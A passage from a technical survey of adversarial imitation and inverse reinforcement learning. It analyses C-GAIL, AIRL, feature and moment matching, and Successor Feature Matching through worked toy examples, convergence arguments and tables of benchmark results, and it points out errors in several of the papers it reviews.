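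The theorem does not explain the oscillation that motivated the paper, because training could drift away from the desired state and still converge smoothly to a nearby saddle point, such as the one at 0.76. Luo and colleagues note that setting λ to zero, as Ho and Ermon mostly did, makes the desired state a fixed point again. Any oscillation at that setting must have another cause.

### The controller in C-GAIL

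Control theory offers a way to repair such a system by adding a correction term, called a controller, to its equations. Luo and colleagues design one for a simplified model that covers a single time step. Each state-action pair then evolves separately, with two unknowns, D and π. Write c for the probability of the state and E for the expert's probability of the action. The controlled equations are

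dD/dt = cE/D − cπ/(1 − D) − k(D − 1/2)

dπ/dt = −c log(1 − D) − cλ log π − cλ + u(π).

The term with k pulls the discriminator towards 1/2. The function u contains constants that cancel the rest of the second equation at the desired state, plus a feedback term α(π/E − 1).

The published proof of stability linearises the equations around the desired state and checks that small deviations die out. With two unknowns, this requires the matrix of the linearised system to have a negative trace and a positive determinant. The determinant is (8cE + k)(cλ − α)/E + 4c². The proof has −4c² instead, a sign error that makes its conditions stricter than necessary. With the correct sign, any α below cλ is enough for stability, even if k is zero. The entropy bonus therefore shifts the equilibrium but helps to stabilise it.

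The k term still affects how quickly the system settles and whether it oscillates. With c = 1, no entropy bonus, α = 0 and an action that the expert chooses with probability 0.2, deviations oscillate and decay at a rate of 0.8 if there is no k term. At k = 1 they decay at a rate of 1.3, and at k = 2.4 they no longer oscillate. At k = 10 the slowest part decays at a rate of only 0.36, because the discriminator stays so close to 1/2 that it barely corrects the learner.

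The one-step model is itself flawed because it doesn't require the action probabilities to sum to one. With λ = 0 and no controller, it raises the probability of every action at the desired state at a rate of c log 2, which can't happen to a real policy. Part of u serves only to cancel this artefact.

The practical method omits u, because computing it requires the expert's action probabilities, and keeps only a penalty of (k/2)(D − 1/2)² in the discriminator's objective. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one step. The penalty also doesn't correct the displacement caused by the entropy bonus, and can increase it, because a discriminator nearer to 1/2 gives the learner a weaker signal to counteract the bonus. For the drinks machine with λ = 0.1, a penalty with k = 10, the largest value they tried, moves the equilibrium from 0.76 to 0.69,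 while with λ = 0 the equilibrium stays at 0.8.

In experiments, the penalty helped considerably. The scores below are mean returns and standard deviations on simulated robots.

| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −349 ± 31 | −293 ± 36 | −53 ± 62 | 3 ± 8 | −18 ± 75 |
| AIRL | −121 ± 28 | 1837 ± 218 | 2536 ± 142 | 269 ± 8 | 1329 ± 134 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1937 ± 227 | 3465 ± 151 | 2830 ± 265 | 298 ± 1 | 2672 ± 95 |
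| GAIL | 2087 ± 187 | 3293 ± 239 | 2579 ± 85 | 295 ± 3 | 2589 ± 121 |
| GAIL with the penalty | 2411 ± 21 | 3435 ± 50 | 2636 ± 8 | 298 ± 0 | 2633 ± 12 |
| Expert | 2408 ± 110 | 3465 ± 162 | 2631 ± 19 | 298 ± 1 | 2631 ± 112 |

The gain in mean return is small except on Ant, but the spread between runs falls by a factor of five to eleven on every task except Swimmer. Behavioural cloning equals or beats the expert's mean return on every task except Ant, so most of these tasks are easy to imitate. AIRL scores lowest of the trained methods on four of the five tasks and scores close to the random policy on Ant.

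Luo and colleagues also added the penalty to a more sample-efficient variant of GAIL that reuses old data. The number of updates needed to reach 95% of the final return fell from 510,000 to 60,000 on Hopper, but only from 430,000 to 410,000 on Walker. On all five tasks, the learner's final state distribution was less than half as far from the expert's as it was without the penalty. On Atari games, the score rose from −7 to 429 on Q*bert, where the expert scored 599, but fell slightly on Seaquest. On Pong, both versions stayed near 0, while the expert scored 21.

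### AIRL's fixed point

AIRL's learner maximises log D − log(1 − D), which is not the negative of the discriminator's objective, so the game is not zero-sum and the theorems about GAIL's saddle points don't automatically apply. The desired state may still be a fixed point of the training dynamics.

The desired state, in which the learner's policy matches the expert's, is an equilibrium if f can represent log π_E. With f = log π_E, the learner's reward f − log π is zero for every action and the discriminator's best output is D = 1/2, so neither can improve its objective by changing alone. If the learner departs from the expert's policy while f stays fixed, its expected reward falls to minus its discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert. This gives AIRL's learner a stronger incentive to stay than GAIL's, which at D = 1/2 with λ = 0 loses no reward until the discriminator changes.

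With one state, the updates also converge to this point. If f is free and follows its gradient continuously, the discriminator's update simplifies to

df(a)/dt = π(a) (π_E(a) − exp f(a)) / (exp f(a) + π(a)).

So f(a) rises when exp f(a) is below π_E(a) and falls when it is above. For the drinks machine, f approaches log 0.8 for tea and log 0.2 for coffee as long as the learner keeps trying both, however often it chooses each. The learner's reward then barely changes over time, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the reward and the policy can't keep cycling in response to each other.

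This argument no longer works with several states, because the target for exp f(s,a) is then ρ_E(s,a)/d_π(s), which changes whenever the learner visits the states in different proportions. Even if training reaches a fixed point, it may not recover the reward. In the three-state example with the coin, the learner has the expert's policy but the wrong reward at the fixed point.

### Extra entropy bonuses in AIRL

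AIRL's reward already contains an entropy bonus of weight 1, through −log π. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add their own. Soft actor-critic, for example, maximises reward plus α times entropy. Inside AIRL it would maximise f + (1 + α)H, and its best policy in a one-state problem is

π ∝ exp(f/(1 + α)) = π_E^(1/(1 + α)).

For the drinks machine with α = 1, the weights are √0.8 and √0.2, a ratio of two to one, so the learner settles at (0.67, 0.33) instead of (0.8, 0.2). The discriminator can then distinguish the learner from the expert, with D = 0.55 for tea and 0.38 for coffee. But f remains log π_E, so with a single state the bonus distorts the policy without changing the recovered reward.

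It also distorts the reward when there are several states, because the learner never matches the expert's state occupancies. In the lunch example with α = 1, the learner at the fixed point turns left with probability 0.65 instead of 0.75. It therefore visits the café less often than the expert does, and f assigns extra reward there to make up for it. When f has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), the extra reward ends up in g, which gives a café lunch a reward of 2.42 instead of 2.20.

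Zhang, Liu and colleagues, whose equilibrium proof the previous section examined, also argue that soft actor-critic distorts the reward, but by a different route. According to their theorem, the recovered reward is

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γαE[log π(a′|s′)].

The last term depends on the expert's policy in the source environment, so r′ may not work in other environments. They recommend recovering the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which doesn't require an entropy bonus.

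The extra term arises because the derivation includes an entropy bonus when it evaluates the recovered reward but not when it evaluates the true reward. Using the same bonus for both, as is appropriate for a soft-optimal expert, makes the term disappear. It also disappears for the strict maximiser that the theorem assumes, if each state has a single best action, because the expert takes that action with probability 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The comparison also omits the −log π in AIRL's own reward, which gives even a learner trained with proximal policy optimisation an entropy bonus of weight 1.

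Their recommendation is still reasonable, because an algorithm with no entropy bonus of its own leaves the total entropy weight at 1. Running soft actor-critic with α = 1 on f alone, without subtracting log π, would have the same effect.

### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Recent theorems mostly concern how much data adversarial imitation needs, both expert trajectories and the learner's own episodes in the environment. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. MB-AIL, from *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), learns a model of the transitions and needs less data when outcomes vary little. The figures below are worst-case orders of magnitude for an error of ε, ignoring the horizon and the complexity of the function classes.

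| Method | What ε measures | Expert trajectories | Learner's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-AIL (2024) | shortfall in return | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| MB-AIL (2025) | shortfall in return | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Min-max IRL, linear rewards (2026) | excess divergence between trajectory distributions | 1/ε | none |
| Dually Regularized AIL (2026) | gap in a regularised game | 1/ε | 1/ε |

For an error ε of 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and 1/ε is 100. All four criteria measure how well the learner performs or how closely it follows the expert, though the last evaluates the policy and the reward together. None of them measures the distance between the learned reward and the true one.

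Zhou and colleagues' Dually Regularized AIL penalises the learner for departing from a reference policy and also penalises the square of the reward. The reference policy can be uniform or a copy of the expert made by behavioural cloning. The two penalties add curvature to the game, which improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The penalties also move the saddle point. If the learner matched the expert, the best reward would be zero everywhere, and the learner would then do best by returning to the reference policy. For the drinks machine with a uniform reference, both penalties at weight 1, and the reward penalty split equally between expert and learner data, the learner at the saddle point chooses tea with probability 0.66. The reward there differs between tea and coffee by 0.72, about half the true difference of 1.39. Weaker penalties bring the policy closer to the expert, but the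 1/ε rate holds only for fixed penalties. Zhou and colleagues stress that the methods pursue different objectives, so their rates are not directly comparable.

One 2026 result does concern the reward's role in training. Practitioners often start adversarial imitation from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, only to watch its performance collapse in the first updates. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace this to the untrained reward. They split the bound on the learner's shortfall after K iterations into several parts, one of which is a reward error:

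(1/K) [ (expert's return − first policy's return under the true reward) − (the same difference under the first reward) ].

Cloning gives a good initial policy, but a random initial reward can still rank that policy above the expert and so push it in the wrong direction. Dividing by K makes this error matter most early in training, when the collapse happens.

Potential shaping doesn't affect the reward error, so any shaped version of the true reward, such as log π_E for a soft-optimal expert, is as good a starting point as the true reward itself. Xu and colleagues therefore train a policy π_BC by behavioural cloning and use log π_BC as the first reward. This estimates the function that AIRL's unrestricted f reaches at the desired equilibrium. With N expert trajectories, the reward error then shrinks as 1/(KN), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound also contains the largest ratio of the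 cloned policy's state visits to the expert's, which becomes infinite if cloning errors lead to a state the expert never visits.

They tested this on eight simulated control tasks with three random seeds each. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining both converged faster, and on four tasks it came close to the expert's return with far fewer interactions than earlier methods.

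The guarantee covers the learner's return in the source environment, and a small reward error is not evidence that the reward will transfer. In the office worker example, log π_E has zero reward error, but if it assigns its values to the turns, it still fails after the premises are swapped.

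## Matching the expert's features

Many theorems about adversarial imitation bound how much the expert's return can exceed the learner's under any reward in some class. When these rewards are weighted sums of known features, such a bound follows from one line of algebra and does not require an equilibrium. The bound applies only to the learner's return and does not determine the weights.

### The return bound

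Let φ(s) be a list of k numbers describing a state, and let the reward be r(s) = w·φ(s), the sum of the features times their weights. A policy's feature expectations are

μ(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ].

Since the reward is linear in the features, the policy's return is w·μ(π). If w has length at most B, and the learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's μ_E, then

|w·μ_E − w·μ(π)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ Bε.

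The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't need to know the expert's weights. The bound can't be improved, because the w of length B that points from μ(π) to μ_E, called the witness, gives a gap of exactly B times the distance between them.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) built a method on this bound and warned that the method might not find the true reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the method this way.

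### Apprenticeship learning

In the office worker example, we can use two features. The first is 1 for each café lunch. The second is 1 for each switch, which is when the worker picks a different place for tomorrow. Features can depend on actions too, as the second one does. The true weights are 2.20 and 0.

| Policy | Café | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Always right (canteen every day) | 0 | 0 |
| Always left (café from day one) | 1 | 1 |
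| Alternate between the two | 0.67 | 2 |
| Expert (left with probability 3/4) | 0.75 | 1.125 |

The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms keeps a running point m, which starts at the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy:

1. Set the weights to w = μ_E − m, and stop if their length is at most ε.
2. Find the policy with the highest return under the reward w·φ, with no entropy bonus.
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations.
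4. Move m to the point nearest μ_E on the line through m and the new feature expectations, and repeat.

Starting from "always right", with ε = 0.05:

| Round | Weights (café, switch) | Distance to expert | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 1.125) | 1.35 | Alternate |
| 2 | (0.34, −0.11) | 0.36 | Always left |
| 3 | (0.008, 0.021) | 0.02 | (stop) |

The final m is a weighted average of the three policies' feature expectations. To achieve it, the learner randomly picks one policy before day zero and follows it from then on: "always left" with probability 56%, "alternate" with 27% and "always right" with 17%. This mixture's true return is 1.63, against the expert's 1.65. But no single run looks like the expert, who chooses afresh each day. The weights don't describe the worker's preferences either. The weight on switching goes from positive to negative and back, although the worker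 doesn't care about switching, because each w only gives the direction of the remaining gap in feature expectations.

The other version of the algorithm picks the unit-length w under which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin. A support vector machine does the same calculation to separate two classes of points. The blog post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far, which makes the method closely related to GAIL.

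Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. For weights of length at most 1, the versions need at most 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations to succeed with probability 1 − δ. Neither bound depends on the number of states. For the office worker, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second bound is about 7,000 demonstrations.

In practice they needed far less. In a 2004 driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the learner reproduced all five, at least qualitatively. They picked each final policy by inspection. The weights mostly made sense, but there were exceptions. For example, in one style the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The weights for it penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left, though the driver had entered neither, and gave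 collisions a slightly positive value.

### Doing better than the expert

Matching features ties the learner to the expert's return from both sides, so a learner that matches a bad driver drives badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by assuming that the sign of every weight is known. They orient the features so that more is never worse, scale the weights to sum to one, and solve

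v* = max over policies, min over weights, of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E.

The policies here include random draws like the one above. The worst-case weights put everything on the feature where the learner gains least, so v* is the largest gain the learner can secure on all features at once. It is never negative because, by the minimax theorem, fixing the weights first does not change v*, and for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert.

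Suppose we know that the office worker dislikes neither the café nor switching. The expert's feature expectations equal those of drawing "always left" with probability 18/32, "alternate" with probability 9/32 and "always right" with probability 5/32. Moving the 5/32 from "always right" to "always left" raises both features by 5/32 ≈ 0.16, which is the best possible improvement. The return under the true reward rises from 1.65 to 1.99.

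The learner improves on the worker if the canteen lunches are mistakes, but it may not if they reflect a taste for something the features leave out. Giving a feature the wrong sign can also make the learner worse than the expert. When a sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative, which forces v* to zero and returns the learner to plain imitation.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeatedly finds the best policy for the current ones. After each round it shrinks every feature's weight, and shrinks it more the better that policy did on the feature relative to the expert. The number of rounds grows with log k instead of k log k. In their driving simulator, a fast expert who was indifferent to collisions had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied that rate, while the new one drove just as fast with 0.5 per second.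 Given a slow expert who tried to crash, the new method drove at medium speed without collisions. It got the same result with no expert at all, so in that case the the behavior came entirely from the signs of the features.

The game's weights aren't an estimate of the expert's weights either. In the lunch example, they settle at 0.75 for the café and 0.25 for switching, the least favourable combination for the learner. The expert's true weights, scaled to sum to one, are 1 and 0.

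### From features to test functions

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, generalise the weighted sums to any class F of test functions, and call the average of a test function a moment. The learner minimises

sup over f in F of E_π[ Σ f(s_t,a_t) ] − E_expert[ Σ f(s_t,a_t) ],

which is known as an integral probability metric. If F contains the true reward and the negative of each of its members, this quantity bounds the return gap. With discounting, and with F the weighted sums of length at most B, it is B‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ again. If F contains every function between −1 and 1, it is zero only when the occupancies are equal.

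GAIL's discriminator also acts as a test function, but inside a logarithmic loss, so Swamy and colleagues describe GAIL as solving this game "or a related" one. Even so, if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the normalised occupancies is J, the expert's and learner's average rewards per step differ by at most 2√(2J) for any reward between −1 and 1. Ho and Ermon saw the flexible discriminator as GAIL's advantage over apprenticeship learning, whose fixed linear class of functions generally can't force the occupancies to match exactly.

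All this assumes that the learner can behave like the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't. The aim is then to find a policy that performs well under every reward in the class, though even the best available policy may do worse than the expert under at least one of them.

### Errors over long horizons

A learner can match rewards or Q-values, and the choice affects how errors add up over an episode of T steps. Matching rewards means comparing the rewards the learner and the expert collect along their own trajectories. Matching Q-values relies on the performance difference lemma, which writes the gap in return as a sum of differences in Q-values between the two policies' actions. One version uses the learner's Q-function at states the expert visited, so recorded data are enough. Another uses the expert's Q-function at states the learner visits,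 so it needs an expert who can say what to do there.

In Swamy and colleagues' bounds, ε is the average error per step after scaling the test functions to a common range. H measures how much a single wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards.

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Return gap at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | its own episodes | εT |
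| Q-values at the expert's states | recorded data only | εT² |
| Q-values at the learner's states | its own episodes, expert's answers | εHT |
| Q-values and state values along whole trajectories | its own episodes | εT² |

The cliff example shows where the extra factor of T comes from. A wrong first action sends the agent over a cliff, where it loses 1 unit of reward per step for the rest of the episode. If an episode has T = 100 steps and the learner makes this mistake 10% of the time, it loses about 10 per episode on average. Comparing actions at the expert's states gives an average error of 0.001 per step, because the mistake can occur at only one of the 100 steps. Comparing rewards gives 0.1 for the same learner, which is 100 times larger, because it also counts the time at the bottom of the cliff.

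Combining rewards and Q-values doesn't improve on rewards alone. In addition to the version in the last row, Swamy and colleagues consider one that expands the first few steps of a Q-function into rewards and keeps a Q-function for the rest. This leaves the bounds in the second and third rows unchanged. The last row's method is still useful when the expert's actions are missing from the data, because state values don't depend on actions.

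Reward matching has its own drawback, since the learner has to search over whole sequences of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, that can mean about a million sequences, compared with 40 separate choices when it matches Q-values.

I would not judge learning from recordings by the T² result alone, because it assumes that ε stays fixed as episodes get longer. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead fix the number of demonstrations, n. They prove that, for a deterministic expert and a policy class shared across time steps, the return gap of behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss grows only linearly with the horizon. At the cliff, n demonstrations contain n examples of the right first action, so the chance of a fall is roughly 1/n and the loss is roughly T/n.

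Imitation is harder when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon T, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. Rounding the actions to a finite set adds its own error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives lower bounds on the total error, of order T times the sum of the statistical and rounding errors.

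### Why a match leaves the weights open

Once μ(π) equals μ_E, the learner and the expert have the same expected return under every weight vector w, since w·μ_E − w·μ(π) is zero. Comparing their returns therefore gives no basis for choosing one weight vector over another.

At a saddle point, the expert's policy must also be optimal for w. In the office worker example, only w = 0 meets this condition without an entropy bonus. The expert's feature expectations lie inside the triangle formed by those of the three deterministic policies, so any non-zero w gives one of the corners a higher return than the expert. An unregularised game that reaches its saddle point here therefore returns a reward of zero everywhere.

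The maximum-entropy principle selects the most random policy that matches the expert's features. Gleave and Toyer show that the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints are the weights of a reward for which this policy is soft-optimal. These weights also maximise the likelihood from the first section.

This recovers the office worker's true weights. The selected policy turns left with odds of three to one in both places. A positive weight on switching would raise those odds at the canteen and lower them at the café, and a negative weight would do the reverse, so the switching weight must be zero. The café's weight must then be log 9 ≈ 2.20.

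That success depends on having few features. With a separate feature for each of the four state-action pairs, a match would guarantee equal returns under any reward on states and actions. But the weights could then express potential shaping, which would leave two of the four undetermined, one for each state. No weighted sum of the café and switching features is a shaping term, so the smaller model has a unique answer. Richer features therefore strengthen the guarantee about returns but make the reward harder to identify.

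### Rewards outside the span of the features

Few features carry the opposite risk, that no weighted sum of them equals the true reward. Suppose the best weighted sum misses the true reward by at most ε_R in any state. The missing part can add or remove at most ε_R/(1 − γ) from each policy's return, so the gap is at most

Bε + 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

Abbeel and Ng call this a "graceful degradation", and Syed and Schapire include the same second term in their analysis. But with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can reduce the return by 2 units even when the features match perfectly.

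One worker from the first section always turns left after a canteen lunch, but only a third of the time after a café lunch. This worker's café expectation is also 0.75, with 1.75 switches. Suppose each switch is worth 1 and the learner's only feature is the café. A learner that draws "always left" with probability 3/4 and "always right" otherwise matches that feature exactly, but makes only 0.75 switches and so loses 1 unit of return. The maximum-entropy policy loses 0.625. Its café weight is log 9, the same as for the original worker, because both workers have the same café expectation.

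Sometimes no feature of a single state is sufficient. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) considers tasks with subgoals that the agent must complete in order. The true reward in these tasks depends on the history, so a learner can match the distribution of individual video frames and still complete the subgoals in the wrong order. The paper proposes matching whole trajectories instead.

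Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, point out that without privileged information, one generally can't ensure that hand-picked features span the expert's reward. They instead learn the features during training, hoping that features able to distinguish many kinds of behaviour will also span the reward.

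## Successor features in place of a learned adversary

To match the expert's features, a learner must estimate how much of each feature its current policy collects, and this amount changes with every update. Jain and colleagues estimate it with successor features, which are feature expectations computed from a given state and action. Their method, Successor Feature Matching (SFM), also uses this estimate to calculate the witness (the reward weights that best separate the expert from the learner), so it doesn't need a discriminator to learn those weights.

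### Successor features

The successor features of a policy π are

ψ(s,a) = E_π[ Σ γ^k φ(s_{t+k}) | s_t = s, a_t = a ].

Peter Dayan introduced the version with one feature per state, the successor representation, in 1993. Barreto and colleagues extended it to general features in 2017.

As an example, a guard watches two posts, the gate and the lobby. The guard starts at the gate and at each step chooses the post for the next one. The features φ are (1, 0) at the gate and (0, 1) in the lobby, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The expert chooses the lobby with probability 4/9, and the learner chooses it with probability 1/9. After discounting, the first step has weight 1 and the later steps have total weight 9, so the expert's feature expectations are ψ_E = (6, 4) and the learner's are ψ_π = (9, 1).

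Successor features obey the same kind of recursion as a value function:

ψ(s,a) = φ(s) + γE[ ψ(s′,a′) ].

If the guard is at the gate and stays there, the learner's successor features are (1, 0) + 0.9 × (9, 1) = (9.1, 0.9). A network can therefore learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, which compares its prediction now with its prediction one step later. The loss is

‖ φ(s) + γψ̄(s′,a′) − ψ(s,a) ‖²,

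where a′ is an action from the current policy and ψ̄ is an older copy of the network. (The printed pseudocode for SFM leaves out γ, without which ψ would grow without limit. The loss in the main text is correct.) The recorded steps can come from any policy, because the learner supplies a′ itself.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w·φ(s), then the policy's ordinary Q-function is

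Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w.

A single network gives the policy's values for every w. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that one can use the best linear approximation when no w fits a reward exactly. The resulting values are then also approximate.

When ψ is a neural network, training may not converge. According to *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there has been little analysis of this case. The paper proves convergence, under stability and regularity conditions, for a variant that also differentiates through the prediction at the next step. SFM uses the standard version, which treats that prediction as fixed.

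### How Successor Feature Matching works

Written out for length B, the witness from the previous section is

w = B(ψ_E − ψ_π) / ‖ψ_E − ψ_π‖.

For the guard, ψ_E − ψ_π is (−3, 3). With B = 1, the witness is (−0.71, 0.71), which penalises the gate and rewards the lobby. Under this reward, the expert's return is −1.41 and the learner's is −5.66. The gap, 4.24, equals the distance between ψ_E and ψ_π.

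SFM calculates ψ_E without a network by summing the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging the totals. If the features depend only on the state, the demonstrations don't need to include actions, so they can be video or motion capture.

The learner's side is harder to estimate. Summing features over its own episodes gives a noisy estimate when γ is close to 1, so Jain and colleagues use steps from a replay buffer, a store of the learner's past experience. Write ψ(s) for the average of ψ(s,a) over the actions the current policy would take in s. Their first proposition is

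ψ_π = E[ ψ(s) − γψ(s′) ] / (1 − γ),

where the average runs over recorded steps from s to s′. Along any path, the terms γ^t(ψ(s_t) − γψ(s_{t+1})) add up to ψ(s₀), because everything after the first term cancels. It makes no difference which policy produced the path.

The cancellation works only if step t of an episode has a weight proportional to γ^t. The proof assumes this weighting, but the pseudocode draws ordinary minibatches from the buffer. If every step is equally likely, the formula gives roughly the average of ψ(s) over all the states in the buffer instead of its value at the start. If the guard already behaves like the expert and the buffer contains long episodes of that behaviour, the estimate is (5.56, 4.44) instead of (6, 4). The learner then shifts towards the gate and ends up choosing the lobby 40% of the time instead of 44%.

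The experiments use 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.99, so equal sampling would give the starting state a weight of only about 0.1. The resulting bias is probably small for a steady gait, where most states have similar futures. It could be larger in tasks whose beginning is very different from the rest.

To update the policy, SFM treats ψ(s,a)·w as the Q-function of an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy together with a value estimate. For the guard, using w = (−3, 3) without rescaling:

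| Post now → next | Gate feature | Lobby feature | Q under the witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate → gate | 9.1 | 0.9 | −24.6 |
| gate → lobby | 8.2 | 1.8 | −19.2 |
| lobby → gate | 8.1 | 1.9 | −18.6 |
| lobby → lobby | 7.2 | 2.8 | −13.2 |

Choosing the lobby is worth 5.4 more from either post, so the update makes that choice more likely. For a policy with random actions, the gradient is w·E[∇log π(a|s) ψ(s,a)]. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the gradient uses the derivative of ψ with respect to the action. SFM estimates w and the factor it multiplies from separate minibatches, because using the same samples for both would correlate their errors and bias the product.

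Jain and colleagues train SFM's feature map φ, a network that turns each state into 128 features, alongside the policy. In their preferred version, a second network must predict the next state from those features and the action, which forces φ to retain the information that matters for the dynamics. They test only indirectly, through the learner's performance, whether such features can express the expert's reward.

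### Results from one demonstration

Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, which simulates moving bodies. The learner had one demonstration, with no actions recorded, and a million steps of practice. They ran each method with ten random seeds. All episodes had the same length, so a method could not score well through a reward that merely favored longer or shorter episodes.

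SFM's mean normalised return was 16% higher than that of its competitors. Three of these, like SFM, learned from states alone, but they trained a discriminator to do so. GAIfO's discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input, and the one in moment matching (MM) takes single states. OPOLO adds a model that predicts the expert's actions. Behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, which fits a value function to the demonstrations, were given the actions as well as the states. The table averages the reported returns for each body.

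| | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4) | Walker (4) | All ten | All ten, weaker optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO | 831 | 564 | 709 | 676 | 562 |
| MM | 839 | 630 | 511 | 624 | 420 |
| OPOLO | 833 | 315 | 801 | 613 | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 224 | 168 | 67 | 139 | – |
| IQ-Learn | 4 | 240 | 63 | 122 | – |

Most of SFM's lead comes from the quadruped. It had the best mean on six of the ten tasks, but all three discriminator methods beat it on the cheetah run task, and OPOLO beat it on two walker tasks. Jain and colleagues also wrote their own versions of GAIfO and state-only MM, so part of the gap may reflect how well they tuned those versions.

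The last column shows the results when TD7, a recent actor-critic algorithm, is replaced with its simpler predecessor TD3. SFM loses 2% of its average return, GAIfO 17% and MM 33%. This is better evidence for SFM than the 16%, because it suggests that the discriminator methods had relied on TD7 to cope with a reward that keeps changing. SFM also worked without the gradient penalties, special optimiser and decaying learning rate that stabilised GAIfO and MM.

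The choice of features mattered at least as much as getting rid of the discriminator. Averaged over the ten tasks, SFM's return with each kind was:

| How SFM gets its features | Average return |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next state (forward dynamics) | 810 |
| Separating the learner from the expert (adversarial) | 731 |
| Reconstructing the state (autoencoder) | 707 |
| Predicting the action between two states (inverse dynamics) | 555 |
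| Fixed random network | 553 |
| Estimating the time between states (Hilbert representation) | 534 |

With any of the bottom three, SFM fell behind all three discriminator methods. Inverse-dynamics features did slightly better than forward-dynamics ones on the walker (850 against 834) but failed on the quadruped (155 against 793). The adversarial features came second, although they again needed some of the stabilising tricks. Predicting the dynamics has since proved useful for pretrained models too, judging by the title of *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026).

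Independent evidence on learning from states alone is less clear-cut. *PROF* (2025) compares offline methods on nine tasks. Its own method, which has a language model write reward functions as code, had the highest total score, but it and a rival each came first on only four tasks. The paper leaves open whether any one method is best on every task. The comparison does not include SFM, which needs to interact with the environment.

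### What "non-adversarial" means here

SFM still solves a min-max problem, in which the weights w maximise the gap between expert and learner and the policy minimises it. But it calculates the best w at every step instead of training a second network, so only the policy's minimisation remains. If w is the unscaled difference ψ_E − ψ_π, a gradient step on the learner's return under w is also a gradient step on half the squared distance between ψ_E and ψ_π.

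In the game xy, two players who both follow their gradients circle the saddle point. SFM corresponds to setting y equal to x at every step, which makes x shrink to zero. "Non-adversarial" therefore fairly describes SFM's training but not its objective.

The policy must still move in small steps. If the guard trained to completion against w = (−3, 3), it would always choose the lobby, and its features would be (1, 9). The next witness would be (5, −5), which would make it always choose the gate, and the policy would alternate between the two forever. Even with small steps, training may not converge, because the distance is not a convex function of the policy's weights, the estimate of ψ lags behind the policy, and the learned features keep changing. Jain and colleagues' two propositions establish the replay estimate and the policy gradient, but not convergence.

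Like a discriminator, the exact witness measures how the learner differs from the expert, not what the expert prefers. The guard's witness gives the lobby a higher reward than the gate because the learner goes to the lobby too rarely. But if the expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward, its odds of 4 to 5 imply that the lobby is worth log(5/4)/0.9 ≈ 0.25 less than the gate. If the learner visited the lobby too often, the witness would have the opposite sign. Once the learner matches the expert, ψ_E − ψ_π is zero, so the witness provides no reward for training another policy.

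An entropy bonus would change this in principle. If the learner minimises half the squared distance minus α times its discounted entropy, it stops just short of a match, at a policy that is soft-optimal for the remaining w with entropy weight α. Dividing w by α gives a reward on the usual scale, which approaches the maximum-entropy weights from the previous section as α shrinks. With α = 0.1, the guard chooses the lobby with probability 0.446 instead of 0.444. The remaining w is about (0.012, −0.012), so w/α makes the lobby worth 0.24 less than the gate, close to the true 0.25.

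This requires fixed features and a very accurate estimate of a tiny difference, and SFM's usual training provides neither. Jain and colleagues do include an entropy bonus in a version with random actions, but only to keep the policy from becoming almost deterministic. (The appendix formula for that version gives the witness the wrong sign, which would drive the learner away from the expert.)

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists SFM among methods that change the imitation or policy search. The paper's own method recovers an explicit reward from recorded data. Successor features can also be used to do this.

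### A reward from the expert's successor features

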